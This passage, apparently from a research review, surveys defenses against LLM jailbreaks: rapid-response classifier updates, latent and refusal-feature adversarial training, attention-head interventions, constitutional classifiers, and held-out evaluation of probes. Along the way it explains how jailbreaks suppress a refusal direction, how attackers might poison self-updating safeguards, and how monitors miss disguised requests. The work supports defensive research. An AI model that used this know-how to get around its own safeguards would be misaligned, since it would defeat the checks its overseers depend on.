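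The factor of 15 is therefore evidence that a classifier can handle modified and recombined versions of attacks it was trained on, much as the recombination hypothesis predicts. Even with these modest changes, the attacks kept 6.4% of their original success rate, compared with 0.4% for the familiar versions. To measure transfer to a new family of attacks, researchers could train a classifier on five of the strategies and test it on the sixth.

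### Rapid response in use

Rapid response is one of Anthropic's ASL-3 protections, which are meant to stop people from using its models to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The others listed in its May 2025 report include classifiers, monitoring and bug bounties. When Anthropic introduced these protections, it said it expected people to find new jailbreaks and would need to improve its defenses quickly. OpenAI describes a similar cycle during testing with the UK AI Security Institute, in which the institute attacked its biosecurity safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them and the institute attacked again.

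Researchers have also started to study defenses that keep learning. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) provides 3,900 dated jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023, so that researchers can train a detector on one period and test it on the next. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches the web for newly published jailbreaks and adds them to its knowledge. It detected 93.9% of attacks from ten strategies, but these included well-known ones such as role-play and optimized suffixes, so the figure doesn't show how it handles unpublished strategies.

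The most detailed account from a working product comes from Sangfor, a Chinese security company. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company has updated a small safeguard classifier since April 2026. Staff confirm that the classifier is missing a new threat and collect at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless samples, and the system retrains the classifier on the most useful samples and the data from previous rounds. Each update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. From April to June, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language that the sample-writing models handled poorly.

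Sangfor's results also show how much training on other threats helps against a new one. The table gives F1 scores, which fall when a classifier misses harmful prompts or blocks harmless ones. A perfect score is 100.

| New threat, in order of training | Original classifier | Last version before training on it | First version trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese rewriting | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
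| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Training on other threats raised the scores by 3 to 11 points, whereas training on the threat itself raised them by 11 to 74. For mathematical notation, five rounds of training on other threats raised the score less than half as much as the one round that included mathematical notation. The smallest gains may be noise, since the score on a public test of mathematical-notation attacks once fell by more than seven points between consecutive versions, before any training on those attacks.

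The table probably understates how well protection transfers, because it includes only threats that the classifier in use had let through and leaves out any new attacks that earlier training had stopped. Also, three of the six threats are new topics rather than new ways of disguising a request. The figures come from the company's own team, which built the main test sets largely from its customers' traffic.

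The original classifier caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts but blocked 66.9% of harmless ones. After training, it caught 97.7% of the harmful prompts and blocked 1.7% of the harmless ones. The classifier improved almost entirely by learning that role-play is usually harmless.

Adding threats did not noticeably harm the classifier's existing performance, unlike some of the joint training on images. Its score on classical Chinese rewriting was still 96.2 after five more rounds. Scores on six general benchmarks changed by about three points at most, and five of them rose. Ming and colleagues attribute this to retraining on all the accumulated data each time.

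### When a fast response is enough

Defenders have to notice an attack before they can respond to it. RapidResponseBench skips this step by giving the defender a confirmed example, and Sangfor's 16 to 24 hours don't include the time before staff learn of a threat. Defenders can't rely on a safeguard classifier to alert them to new attacks, because it can miss them. In a test reported in *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), Llama Guard caught 72% of plainly worded harmful requests but only 12 to 50% of the same requests in three disguised forms.

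AdaptiveGuard looks for prompts that are unlike its training data, whether or not they appear harmful. It compares a prompt's internal features $f(x)$ with the average features $\mu_c$ of safe and unsafe training prompts, using

$$d_c(x)=\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c)},$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how the features normally vary. If the prompt is far from both averages, the system flags it and learns from it. Yang and colleagues report that it caught 95.5% of unfamiliar jailbreaks, though they had used other jailbreaks to teach it what unusual prompts look like. When Ming and colleagues tested it on Sangfor's threats, it flagged 20 to 60% of the prompts for four of them and did not respond at all to the two kinds of misinformation, which read like ordinary text. They were comparing it with their own system, but the explanation is plausible, since the perplexity filter has the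 same weakness.

Developers also pay outsiders to find attacks. Through its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, Anthropic asks researchers for universal jailbreaks and uses their attempts to test whether its monitoring detects them. Peng and colleagues point out that this helps most if well-meaning researchers find the same kinds of attack as malicious users.

Developers also have to respond before serious harm occurs. An update after one day may prevent most misuse that takes weeks of conversation with a jailbroken model, but if a single answer is enough, it comes too late for the first victims. Developers therefore need to know which jailbreaks are most urgent. Anthropic notes that there is no agreed framework for rating jailbreak severity, and has proposed one.

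Finally, the developer must host the model, because people who have downloaded an open model can ignore the update or run it without a classifier.

Attackers can also exploit the way a defense learns from attacks. Peng and colleagues warn that people who know how the system responds may design attacks around it. Sangfor requires human confirmation before each update, partly to stop attackers from feeding the classifier misleading examples.

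### Can any finite set of guardrails stop every attack?

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that no finite set of guardrails can protect against every new attack. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026. NIST, the US standards institute where Vassilev works, presented it as a mathematical proof that developers must keep monitoring and updating their systems.

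The proof adapts mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Let $K(x)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the prompt $x$. Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, but infinitely many prompts are forbidden, so infinitely many forbidden prompts have $K(x)>n$.

Now suppose that a reliable checker could verify a proof of $K(x)>n$ for at least one forbidden prompt. Someone could then write a program that goes through all prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts one, and outputs the corresponding prompt. The program needs a fixed number of bits $c$ for its instructions and about $\log_2 n$ bits to specify $n$. For large enough $n$,

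$$c+\log_2 n<n,$$

so a program shorter than $n$ bits outputs $x$. This contradicts $K(x)>n$. The checker therefore can't verify any statement of this kind, even though infinitely many of them are true.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem is about proving how complex a prompt is, and a guardrail can block a prompt without knowing its complexity. The prompts in the proof also come from a set defined as those the policy blocks. A guardrail that refuses everything is a counterexample, since it is finite and no prompt gets past it.

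Such a guardrail would be useless, so a sound version of the argument has to account for false refusals. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) does this for guardrails that decide which programs an AI agent may run. It proves that no algorithm can block every program with a given kind of behavior while allowing all others, except in trivial cases. It also proves no finite list of forbidden programs can include all the dangerous ones. These results apply to jailbreaks only by analogy, because whether an answer is harmful depends on people's judgment as well as on what a program computes.

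Experience suggests that Vassilev's conclusion is true for useful models, but it doesn't show how much effort a successful attack takes. A safeguard that fails once in a thousand attempts and one that fails once in a trillion can both be bypassed, but the second might keep out nearly every attacker. Vassilev acknowledges that the proof gives attackers no method for finding a successful prompt. He recommends continuing to search for attacks, updating the guardrails and preparing to recover from failures, so that finding new exploits takes more resources than attackers have. The advice is sensible, but the theorem doesn't show whether it will work or how many resources it will require.

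*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) addresses how much time a defender needs, in the case of a gatekeeper that vets an AI agent's plans. With a time limit, a checker can decide whether any given plan follows the rules, but a checker that is always right must use nearly all the allotted time on some plans. The gatekeeper's task is easier if it may reject some acceptable plans. How long an attacker would need to get past it is a separate question.

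The cost of an attack has to be measured. In a week-long challenge that Anthropic ran in February 2025, 339 people had more than 300,000 chats with a protected version of Claude. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams earned a total of $55,000 and that one of them passed all eight levels with a universal jailbreak. OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards to $50,000 in July 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Rewards are only a rough guide to the cost of an attack, since researchers may also work for the reputation and criminals may value a jailbreak far more.

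## Can a defense work without examples of attacks?

A defense can work without examples of jailbreaks, at least against the published attacks tried so far. Several recent methods train only on plain harmful requests and still stop most adversarial suffixes, rewordings and human-written jailbreaks. But most of the evidence comes from the methods' inventors, who tested them on small open models. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have faced tougher testing by outsiders, though their training data includes imitations of known jailbreaks.

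An experiment in *Steering Beyond the Support* by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) shows why a developer might want to do without attack examples. They trained AlphaSteer, an existing defense that pushes a model's internal activations toward refusal, for Mistral-7B on a growing list of attacks. The scores below measure how harmful the model's answers were, so lower is better.

| Attacks in training | Suffixes | AutoDAN | Mutated templates | PAIR | TAP | Few-shot |
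|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffixes | 8.8 | 35.8 | 27.1 | 38.5 | 41.3 | 18.8 |
| Suffixes, AutoDAN | 8.1 | 1.9 | 24.4 | 37.5 | 38.4 | 16.7 |
| Suffixes, AutoDAN, templates | 8.4 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 35.7 | 36.7 | 16.4 |
| All six | 8.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.8 |

Adding an attack to the training greatly improved the defense against that attack but did little against the others. Chen and colleagues were arguing for a rival method, but this pattern matches Sangfor's experience with new threats. If the pattern holds generally, a developer who collects attacks will always be weak against the next one, so it makes sense to look for something all attacks have in common.

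### Training with disturbed activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) looks for that common element inside the model. Ordinary adversarial training alters the input, whereas LAT alters the activations partway through the network. Let $f_\theta$ be the early layers, which turn an input $x_i$ into activations, and $g_\theta$ the remaining layers, which turn activations into an output. The developer solves

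$$\min_\theta\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\;\ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

As in ordinary adversarial training, the model learns to withstand the most damaging disturbance $\delta_i$ of size at most $\varepsilon$ that a search can find. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, expected this to help because a network's later layers represent concepts more compactly than its inputs do. The internal state that triggers a failure is comparatively easy to find, though the wording that triggers it may be very hard to find. In terms of the feature-variation bound, LAT is meant to make the output less sensitive to a shift in features, whatever caused the shift.

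The best results came from images. Casper and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and tested it on 18 attacks from the benchmark by Kang and colleagues, none of which they had used in training. They varied the size of the disturbance and plotted accuracy on clean images against accuracy under attack. Latent adversarial training (LAT) produced all the best trade-offs and improved the area under the curve by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. Ordinary adversarial training made most of the models it was used on more vulnerable to the new attacks. Kang and colleagues had found the opposite, perhaps because they used adversarial training from the start, while Casper and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained model for one pass through the data.

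The advantage was much smaller for text. On a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, LAT improved performance against human-written attacks only 1.1% more than adversarial training on the model's word representations did. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, but they did plant trojans, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, in Llama-2-7B and try to remove them without knowing the triggers. LAT did better than ordinary adversarial training on one dataset and worse on the other, and in some configurations either method could make the trojan stronger. They found that LAT was sensitive to the choice of layer, and they had no principled way to choose $\varepsilon$.

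### A refusal feature that many attacks suppress

LAT searches for the worst disturbance in any direction. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, argue that the search is unnecessary because jailbreaks mostly push activations in one known direction. They call it the refusal feature and calculate it at each layer $l$ with the same kind of subtraction that Chua and colleagues used:

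$$r_l=\frac{1}{|D_{\text{harm}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harm}}}h_l(x)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D_{\text{safe}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{safe}}}h_l(x),$$

where $h_l(x)$ is the activation at the last token of the user's message.

The researchers applied four attacks (optimized suffixes, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written jailbreaks) to Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. For each attack, they measured how successful jailbreaks shifted the activations compared with the plain request. On all three models, all four attacks shifted the activations in roughly the opposite direction to $r_l$, and the match was far closer than chance would explain. When the researchers reran the successful jailbreaks while resetting the refusal feature to its usual value for plain harmful requests, nearly all the jailbreaks stopped working.

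This is good evidence that the four attacks suppress the same feature, but the resetting experiment can't establish Yu and colleagues' claim that the mechanism is universal. Earlier research found that adding the refusal feature makes models refuse, so resetting it might block even a jailbreak that works in some other way. The rewording attack tested by Chua and colleagues may be one such jailbreak, since it left the refusal signal active. Suppressing a shared feature may explain much of how jailbreaks work, even if some attacks don't rely on it.

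Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) puts the shared direction to use. The developer removes the refusal feature from the model's activations during training and teaches the model to refuse without it. The loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harm}}\big[q\log p_\theta(y\mid x,H-R)+(1-q)\log p_\theta(y\mid x,H)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x,H)\big].$$

Here $H$ stands for the model's activations at all layers, $H-R$ for the same activations without the refusal feature, and $q$ for the probability of removing it. The target answer $y$ is a refusal for harmful requests and a helpful answer for harmless ones. Training changes the model, so the developer recalculates the feature every four steps. The training set had 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones and 150 harmless requests that look risky.

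The table gives attack success rates in percent. "Refusal training" uses the same data as ReFAT but leaves the refusal feature in place. The last column gives the rates for an attacker who can remove the refusal feature directly, which requires access to the model's internals.

| Model and training | Suffixes | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, no extra training | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 53.3 |
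| Llama-3-8B, refusal training | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 50.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, LAT | 9.1 | 20.7 | 0.1 | 6.3 | 45.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B, no extra training | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal training | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 | 70.0 |
| Mistral-7B, R2D2 | 22.7 | 39.5 | 27.4 | 19.2 | 44.6 |
| Mistral-7B, ReFAT | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 |

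The comparison with refusal training is the most informative because the two methods differ only in that ReFAT removes the feature. On Mistral-7B, the success rate of suffix attacks fell from 57.5% with refusal training to 16.6% with ReFAT, although the model had never trained on a suffix. ReFAT also did better against suffixes than R2D2, which trains on them, although R2D2 did much better in its inventors' own test. The LAT row is for a model that another team trained on different data, so it shows that LAT can help against jailbreaks but not how it compares with ReFAT.

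ReFAT also takes little compute. Yu and colleagues count 1.5 forward passes through the model and 1 backward pass for ReFAT, compared with 2,566 and 6 for R2D2. ReFAT caused few extra false refusals. The share of risky-looking harmless requests that Mistral-7B answered fell from 92.4% to 88.4%, the same as with refusal training, and the other two models barely changed. But the test requests came from the same collection as the 150 risky-looking ones used in training, so the models might refuse unfamiliar ones more often.

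More than one in five PAIR attacks still succeeded against Mistral-7B. Yu and colleagues found that the suffixes that still worked on Llama-3-8B often pushed the model into another language or an informal dialect. The harmless requests used to calculate the refusal feature were in standard English, so the feature may be unreliable in other languages and dialects. Mismatched generalization would predict this, and it means that even a defense without attack examples depends on the variety of its ordinary examples.

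Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found a possible drawback of LAT. In Llama-2-7B, LAT concentrated the difference between harmful and harmless requests in two directions, which accounted for about 74% of the variation, compared with 54% for the top two in the original model. A concentrated feature is easier to remove. After the researchers removed each model's own refusal direction, the LAT model refused 16.9% of harmful requests, compared with 20.4% for the original and 38.1% for a model adversarially trained on word representations. The first two figures don't differ statistically, but LAT clearly did worse than the third model. This matters mostly for open models, because users of a hosted model can't edit its activations.

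### Simulated jailbreaks

Chen and colleagues combine LAT's search with a separate correction mechanism. Their defense is a form of steering, which changes the model's activations as it runs without changing its weights. It starts with a plain harmful request that the model refuses, then looks for directions $v$ that cause large and consistent changes later in the network when added to an early layer. Many of these directions act as jailbreaks, though nobody had to write a jailbreak prompt to find them. Of 512 directions, an average of 148 got Llama-3-8B to comply with a given harmful request, and an average of 267 did so for Mistral-7B.

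The defense uses a small network $f_\phi$ that gives each activation $h$ a score, with higher scores for activations that lead to refusal. While the model runs, the defense repeatedly moves the activation uphill:

$$h\leftarrow h+\eta\,\nabla f_\phi(h).$$

The slope $\nabla f_\phi(h)$ should be steep for jailbroken activations, so that they move a long way, and flat for harmless ones, so that they stay put. Training alternates between an attacker and a defender:

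$$\text{attacker:}\quad \max_V\; -\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f_\phi(h_r+Rv)\|^2+\gamma L_{\text{dir}}(V)$$

$$\text{defender:}\quad \min_\phi\; L_g(\phi)+\lambda_1\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f_\phi(h_b)\|^2-\lambda_2\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f_\phi(h_r+Rv)\|^2$$

Here $h_r$ is the activation for a refused request, $h_b$ is the activation for a harmless one, $V$ is the set of directions, and $R$ is the distance moved. The attacker looks for simulated jailbreaks where the slope is too gentle to correct them. $L_{\text{dir}}$ rewards directions with large effects that differ from each other. The defender makes the slope steeper at those jailbreaks and keeps it flat for harmless requests. $L_g$ trains $f_\phi$ to score refusals higher than everything else.

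*Steering Beyond the Support* reports attack success rates mostly below 5% across three models and the six attacks in the AlphaSteer experiment. AlphaSteer reached similar levels only for attacks in its training data. As training went on, the simulated jailbreaks covered more of the space that real jailbreaks occupy, which supports the idea behind the method. But the method's inventors chose the attacks, all of which were well known, and the models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. A new attack could also produce activations unlike any that the search finds.

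### Rescaling attention heads

The strongest evidence against the pessimistic prediction from image research comes from a defense that learns from 15 plain harmful requests. Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AttentionSwitch*, intervene on attention heads, the components of a language model that control how each token draws on information from earlier ones. They leave the model's weights alone and turn the output of some heads up or down. For each selected head and token, the output is multiplied by

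$$\alpha=\exp\Big[\log 5\cdot\tanh\Big(\frac{\tilde q^{\top}w}{\sqrt{d}}+b\Big)\Big],$$

where $\tilde q$ is the (normalized) query vector that the head uses to look for relevant tokens, $d$ is its length, and $w$ and $b$ are learned. Since $\tanh$ stays between $-1$ and $1$, a head's output can shrink to a fifth of its size or grow to five times its size. Training selects 20% of the heads and learns their scaling at the same time. The goal is for the model to refuse the harmful examples as it already refuses other harmful requests, and to answer the harmless ones as before. With 15 examples of each, this takes about a minute.

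Obidov and colleagues tested the defense on five open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. When trained only on plain harmful requests, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, compared with 96.6% when the harmful training examples included suffixes and human-written jailbreaks. It wrongly refused about 10% of risky-looking harmless requests in both cases. When trained only on suffixes, it rejected 97.2% of attacks.

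Without a defense, the five models already rejected 71% of the attacks. Six of the nine attacks add optimized strings to the request, and one is an undisguised harmful request, so these averages give little weight to other types of attack. The table shows the main types separately, with the published results averaged over the five models, in percent.

| Harmful examples in training | Plain requests rejected | Human-written jailbreaks rejected | Suffixes rejected | PAIR rejected | Harmless requests refused |
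|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 90.4 | 57.2 | 69.5 | 48.9 | 8.6 |
| Plain requests only | 99.3 | 94.4 | 95.6 | 93.8 | 10.3 |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 99.8 | 98.9 | 97.5 | 98.5 | 11.1 |
| Suffixes only | 99.1 | 93.7 | 98.1 | 92.3 | 11.4 |

The version trained on suffixes let through 1.9% of suffixes and 7.7% of PAIR attacks, a transfer gap of about six percentage points. For R2D2, the gap was about 42 points. The setups differ too much for an exact comparison, but a difference this large is hard to dismiss. There is a transfer gap, as expected from the analogy with image classifiers, but it is far smaller than the image results suggest.

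Attack examples still helped. Training on human-written jailbreaks alone raised the average rejection rate to 98.3%, which halved the number of attacks that got through compared with training on plain requests. The mixed training set did unexpectedly badly on DeepSeek-7B, which rejected 72.8% of human-written jailbreaks after training on all three types, but 93.2% after training on plain requests alone. The mixed set had only five examples of each type, so the choice of examples may matter as much as their type.

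The version trained on plain requests also used some jailbreaks, because Obidov and colleagues chose the method's settings with a validation set that included 20 of them, half suffixes and half human-written. The effect is probably small because there are few settings, but a strict test would have chosen them using plain requests too. Average rejection fell to 85.2% when the attacker tuned suffixes and PAIR prompts against the defended models.

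The largest gap in the evidence is that the tests leave out encodings, other languages and many-turn conversations. Mismatched generalization predicts that defenses will transfer worst to encodings and other languages, and few safeguards have handled many-turn conversations well. AttentionSwitch shows that a small change inside a model can make it apply its existing refusals to differently worded English requests, but not that the same change would work on requests that the model's refusal training never taught it to recognize.

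### Monitoring attention without training

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, tested several of those missing attacks, with a defense that needs no training at all. It watches how widely the model spreads its attention at one layer. If a head gives weights $p_1,\dots,p_n$ to $n$ earlier tokens, the spread is the normalized entropy

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\log p_i,$$

which is 0 when all the attention goes to one token and 1 when it is even. TERM compares the spread while the model writes its answer with the spread at the end of the prompt. An unusual and lasting increase raises a control signal $C_t$ between 0 and 1. The layer normally adds an update to the activations, and TERM multiplies that update by

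$$\omega_t=\max(-1,\;1-\beta C_t),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength. A weak signal leaves the update almost unchanged, and a strong one reverses it.

The table shows the percentage of attacks blocked and the percentage of harmless but risky-looking requests refused. The first is an average over seven attacks, which included ciphers, other languages and requests nested in ordinary tasks.

| Model | Blocked, no defense | Blocked, TERM | Refused, no defense | Refused, TERM |
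|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1 | 97.0 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 | 98.4 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.3 | 89.3 | 13.7 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 42.7 | 63.3 | 8.7 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.7 | 68.4 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.7 | 79.1 | 2.9 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0 | 84.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

TERM improved the study's three main models far more than most of the others. On those three, it blocked nearly every attack, including ciphers that had succeeded every time, and reduced false refusals. On Qwen3-8B, attacks that nest a request in an ordinary task still succeeded 86% of the time. If TERM acted on a mechanism common to all jailbreaks, its results should not depend so heavily on the model.

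It is also unclear why TERM works. When Dang and colleagues prevented it from reversing the update, it blocked only 41.7% of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, hardly more than with no defense. Yet reversing a layer's contribution has no obvious connection to refusing. The activations did move toward refusal on suffix prompts, and general instruction following did not suffer, so the defense isn't just breaking the model. But the block rate doesn't separate clear refusals from garbled answers to jailbreaks, and it would help to know how many of each occurred. Dang and colleagues leave adaptive and many-turn attacks to future work.

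TERM's results can't be ranked against AttentionSwitch's. Both teams attacked Llama-3.1-8B with optimized suffixes, but the undefended model blocked 90.6% of these attacks in one study and 60% in the other.

### Classifiers trained from a written description

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Anthropic, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of the kinds of content to block and to allow, instead of from the model's activations. For chemistry, the list might allow questions about household products and block instructions for making chemical weapons. A language model uses the list to write many harmful and harmless examples, and the developer trains one classifier on them to screen inputs and another to screen outputs. The output classifier scores an answer while the model is writing it, so the system can stop the answer partway through. To cover a new danger, the developer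 edits the list and generates new examples.

The method still uses some attack examples. Anthropic also had language models translate and reword the training examples and put them into the style of known jailbreaks. The classifiers' success therefore doesn't show that a description alone would have been enough. To find out, researchers would have to train the same classifiers without the jailbreak styles and compare the two versions.

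Anthropic invited outsiders to attack an early version over about two months. It estimates that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody found a universal jailbreak that worked on all ten. That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. An improved version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Then, in the public challenge of February 2025, one team found a universal jailbreak. The machine-written jailbreaks were useful for measuring progress, but they didn't cover everything that determined people could do.

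*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the successor. The earlier output classifier read answers on their own, so attackers could get past it by asking for answers that looked harmless out of context. The new classifier reads the answer together with the conversation. Running it on every exchange would take a lot of computation, so a lighter first stage screens all traffic and passes on only suspicious exchanges. The system also uses probes. Anthropic reports that the full system takes a fortieth of the computation of running the new classifier on every exchange and refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's.

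This is much stronger evidence than a low success rate on published attacks, because the testers could change their approach whenever the system blocked them. However, Anthropic ran the tests and set the standard for success, and a jailbreak that gets answers to only some of the questions could still be dangerous. The classifiers also have an easier task than the other defenses here. They protect against a few narrow dangers, such as chemical and biological weapons, whereas ReFAT and AttentionSwitch are meant to make a model refuse all kinds of harmful requests.

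### New disguises and new harms

These defenses do without examples of disguises, but they all need information about what is harmful. ReFAT learned this from 5,000 requests, AttentionSwitch from 15, and Constitutional Classifiers from a written list. Even TERM relied on harmful requests for the choice of which layer to monitor. The approach should therefore work better against new ways of asking for something already forbidden than against new kinds of harm. Two of the threats that Sangfor's classifier missed were new kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language, so a defense against disguises would not have helped.

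AttentionSwitch could learn from so few examples because the models could already refuse harmful requests, and its training, like ReFAT's, only had to extend that behavior. This may also explain why these defenses transferred better than adversarially trained image classifiers. A language model has some concept of a harmful request, which it can apply when the request looks different, whereas a classifier trained to resist small pixel changes has no general concept of an attacked image to apply to fog or snow. This advantage depends on the model recognizing what the disguised request means. The suffixes that still beat ReFAT by changing the language suggest that, in those cases, a model can recognize a harmful request and still fail to refuse it. None of the four activation-based defenses has published results on many-turn conversations, where the harmful purpose may not appear in any single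 message.

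## How should a test with held-out attack families be built?

The hardest part of building a test with held-out attack families is deciding what counts as a family, because a boundary in the wrong place leaves attacks similar to the test attacks in the training data. Testers also need to hold the false refusal rate constant, make enough attack attempts and check that their judge is accurate. Otherwise, the difference they report between a defense's performance on training families and on held-out families may have another cause.

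### Holding out whole datasets

Published prompts are already grouped into datasets, so a researcher can hold out a dataset without first defining attack families. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this with 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. Fomin trained linear probes to separate malicious from harmless prompts using a model's activations at the end of the user's message.

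The main measure was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A probe gives every prompt a score $s$, and AUC is the chance that a random malicious prompt $x^+$ scores higher than a random harmless one $x^-$, with ties counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=P\big[s(x^+)>s(x^-)\big]+\tfrac12 P\big[s(x^+)=s(x^-)\big].$$

A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5. AUC doesn't depend on the developer's threshold for blocking.

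Fomin compared two ways of testing. In five-fold cross-validation, the usual method, the researcher shuffles all the prompts, splits them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. Every dataset then contributes prompts to both training and testing. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the researcher trains on all the datasets but one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. (Fomin merged two similar datasets, which left 17 to hold out.)

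| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, held-out datasets | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The two AUCs printed for the smallest model differ by 16.9 points, so one of its figures must be slightly off.) For Llama, cross-validation suggests that the probe misorders about one pair of prompts in 250, but on held-out datasets it misordered one in 11.

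Setting aside part of each dataset for testing, another common practice, hid the problem just as well, with an AUC of 0.997. The loss in accuracy from holding out a whole dataset varied widely. On one mixture of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, accuracy fell from 94.5% on the dataset's own test portion to 69.1% when Fomin held out the whole dataset. On another, it fell by only 1.2 points. Results on one model also did not predict results on another. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections hidden in the results of software tools, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

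*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) repeated the test with 29 datasets and five kinds of probe, and AUC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92. The two studies share an author, so this is not an independent replication. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), a separate study, found a similar drop, from about 0.98 on familiar data to 0.80 on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreaks its probe had not trained on.

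The size of Fomin's gap is uncertain. The held-out AUC pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, and if their scales differ, some prompts will be ranked wrongly for that reason alone. Within single datasets of mixed prompts, where differences in scale can't affect the ranking, AUC on Llama ranged from 0.655 to 0.994. Other choices made the gap look smaller. For the models other than Llama, Fomin chose which layer to read by its held-out accuracy. About a tenth of the prompts, all harmless, had exact copies in another dataset, and those copies stayed in the training data when the prompts' own dataset was held out.

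### Dataset shortcuts

A dataset shortcut is a feature that helps a probe infer a prompt's label by identifying which dataset the prompt comes from. Eleven of Fomin's 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts or only harmless ones. One of the harmless datasets consists of Enron emails, so a probe that learns "company emails are harmless" gets them all right without learning anything about attacks. A classifier trained to name the dataset was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing, so such shortcuts were readily available.

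Fomin looked for shortcuts with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. Let $w_j$ be the weight that the classifier gives to feature $j$, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is missing from training. The feature's retention is

$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A retention near 1 means a feature's weight hardly depends on any single dataset. Fomin counted features with retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. They made up 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama and 44% on Gemma. The Llama figure was 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

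Removing the shortcuts on Llama barely changed the results, because other features carried the same information. Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the datasets, also failed to close it. A tester therefore can't rely on cleaning up the probe afterwards and has to build the test so that shortcuts don't improve the probe's score.

A simple check is to measure how well an irrelevant feature predicts the labels. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, a classifier given only prompt length had an AUC between 0.49 and 0.62, so length can't explain much of the probe's success. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a probe that failed a similar check. It separated two collections of harmless prompts (AUC 0.866) better than harmful prompts from harmless ones (0.643), so it was largely detecting topics. It also helps to include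 harmless prompts written in the style of harmful ones, as *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) does.

### Why a held-out dataset is not a held-out family

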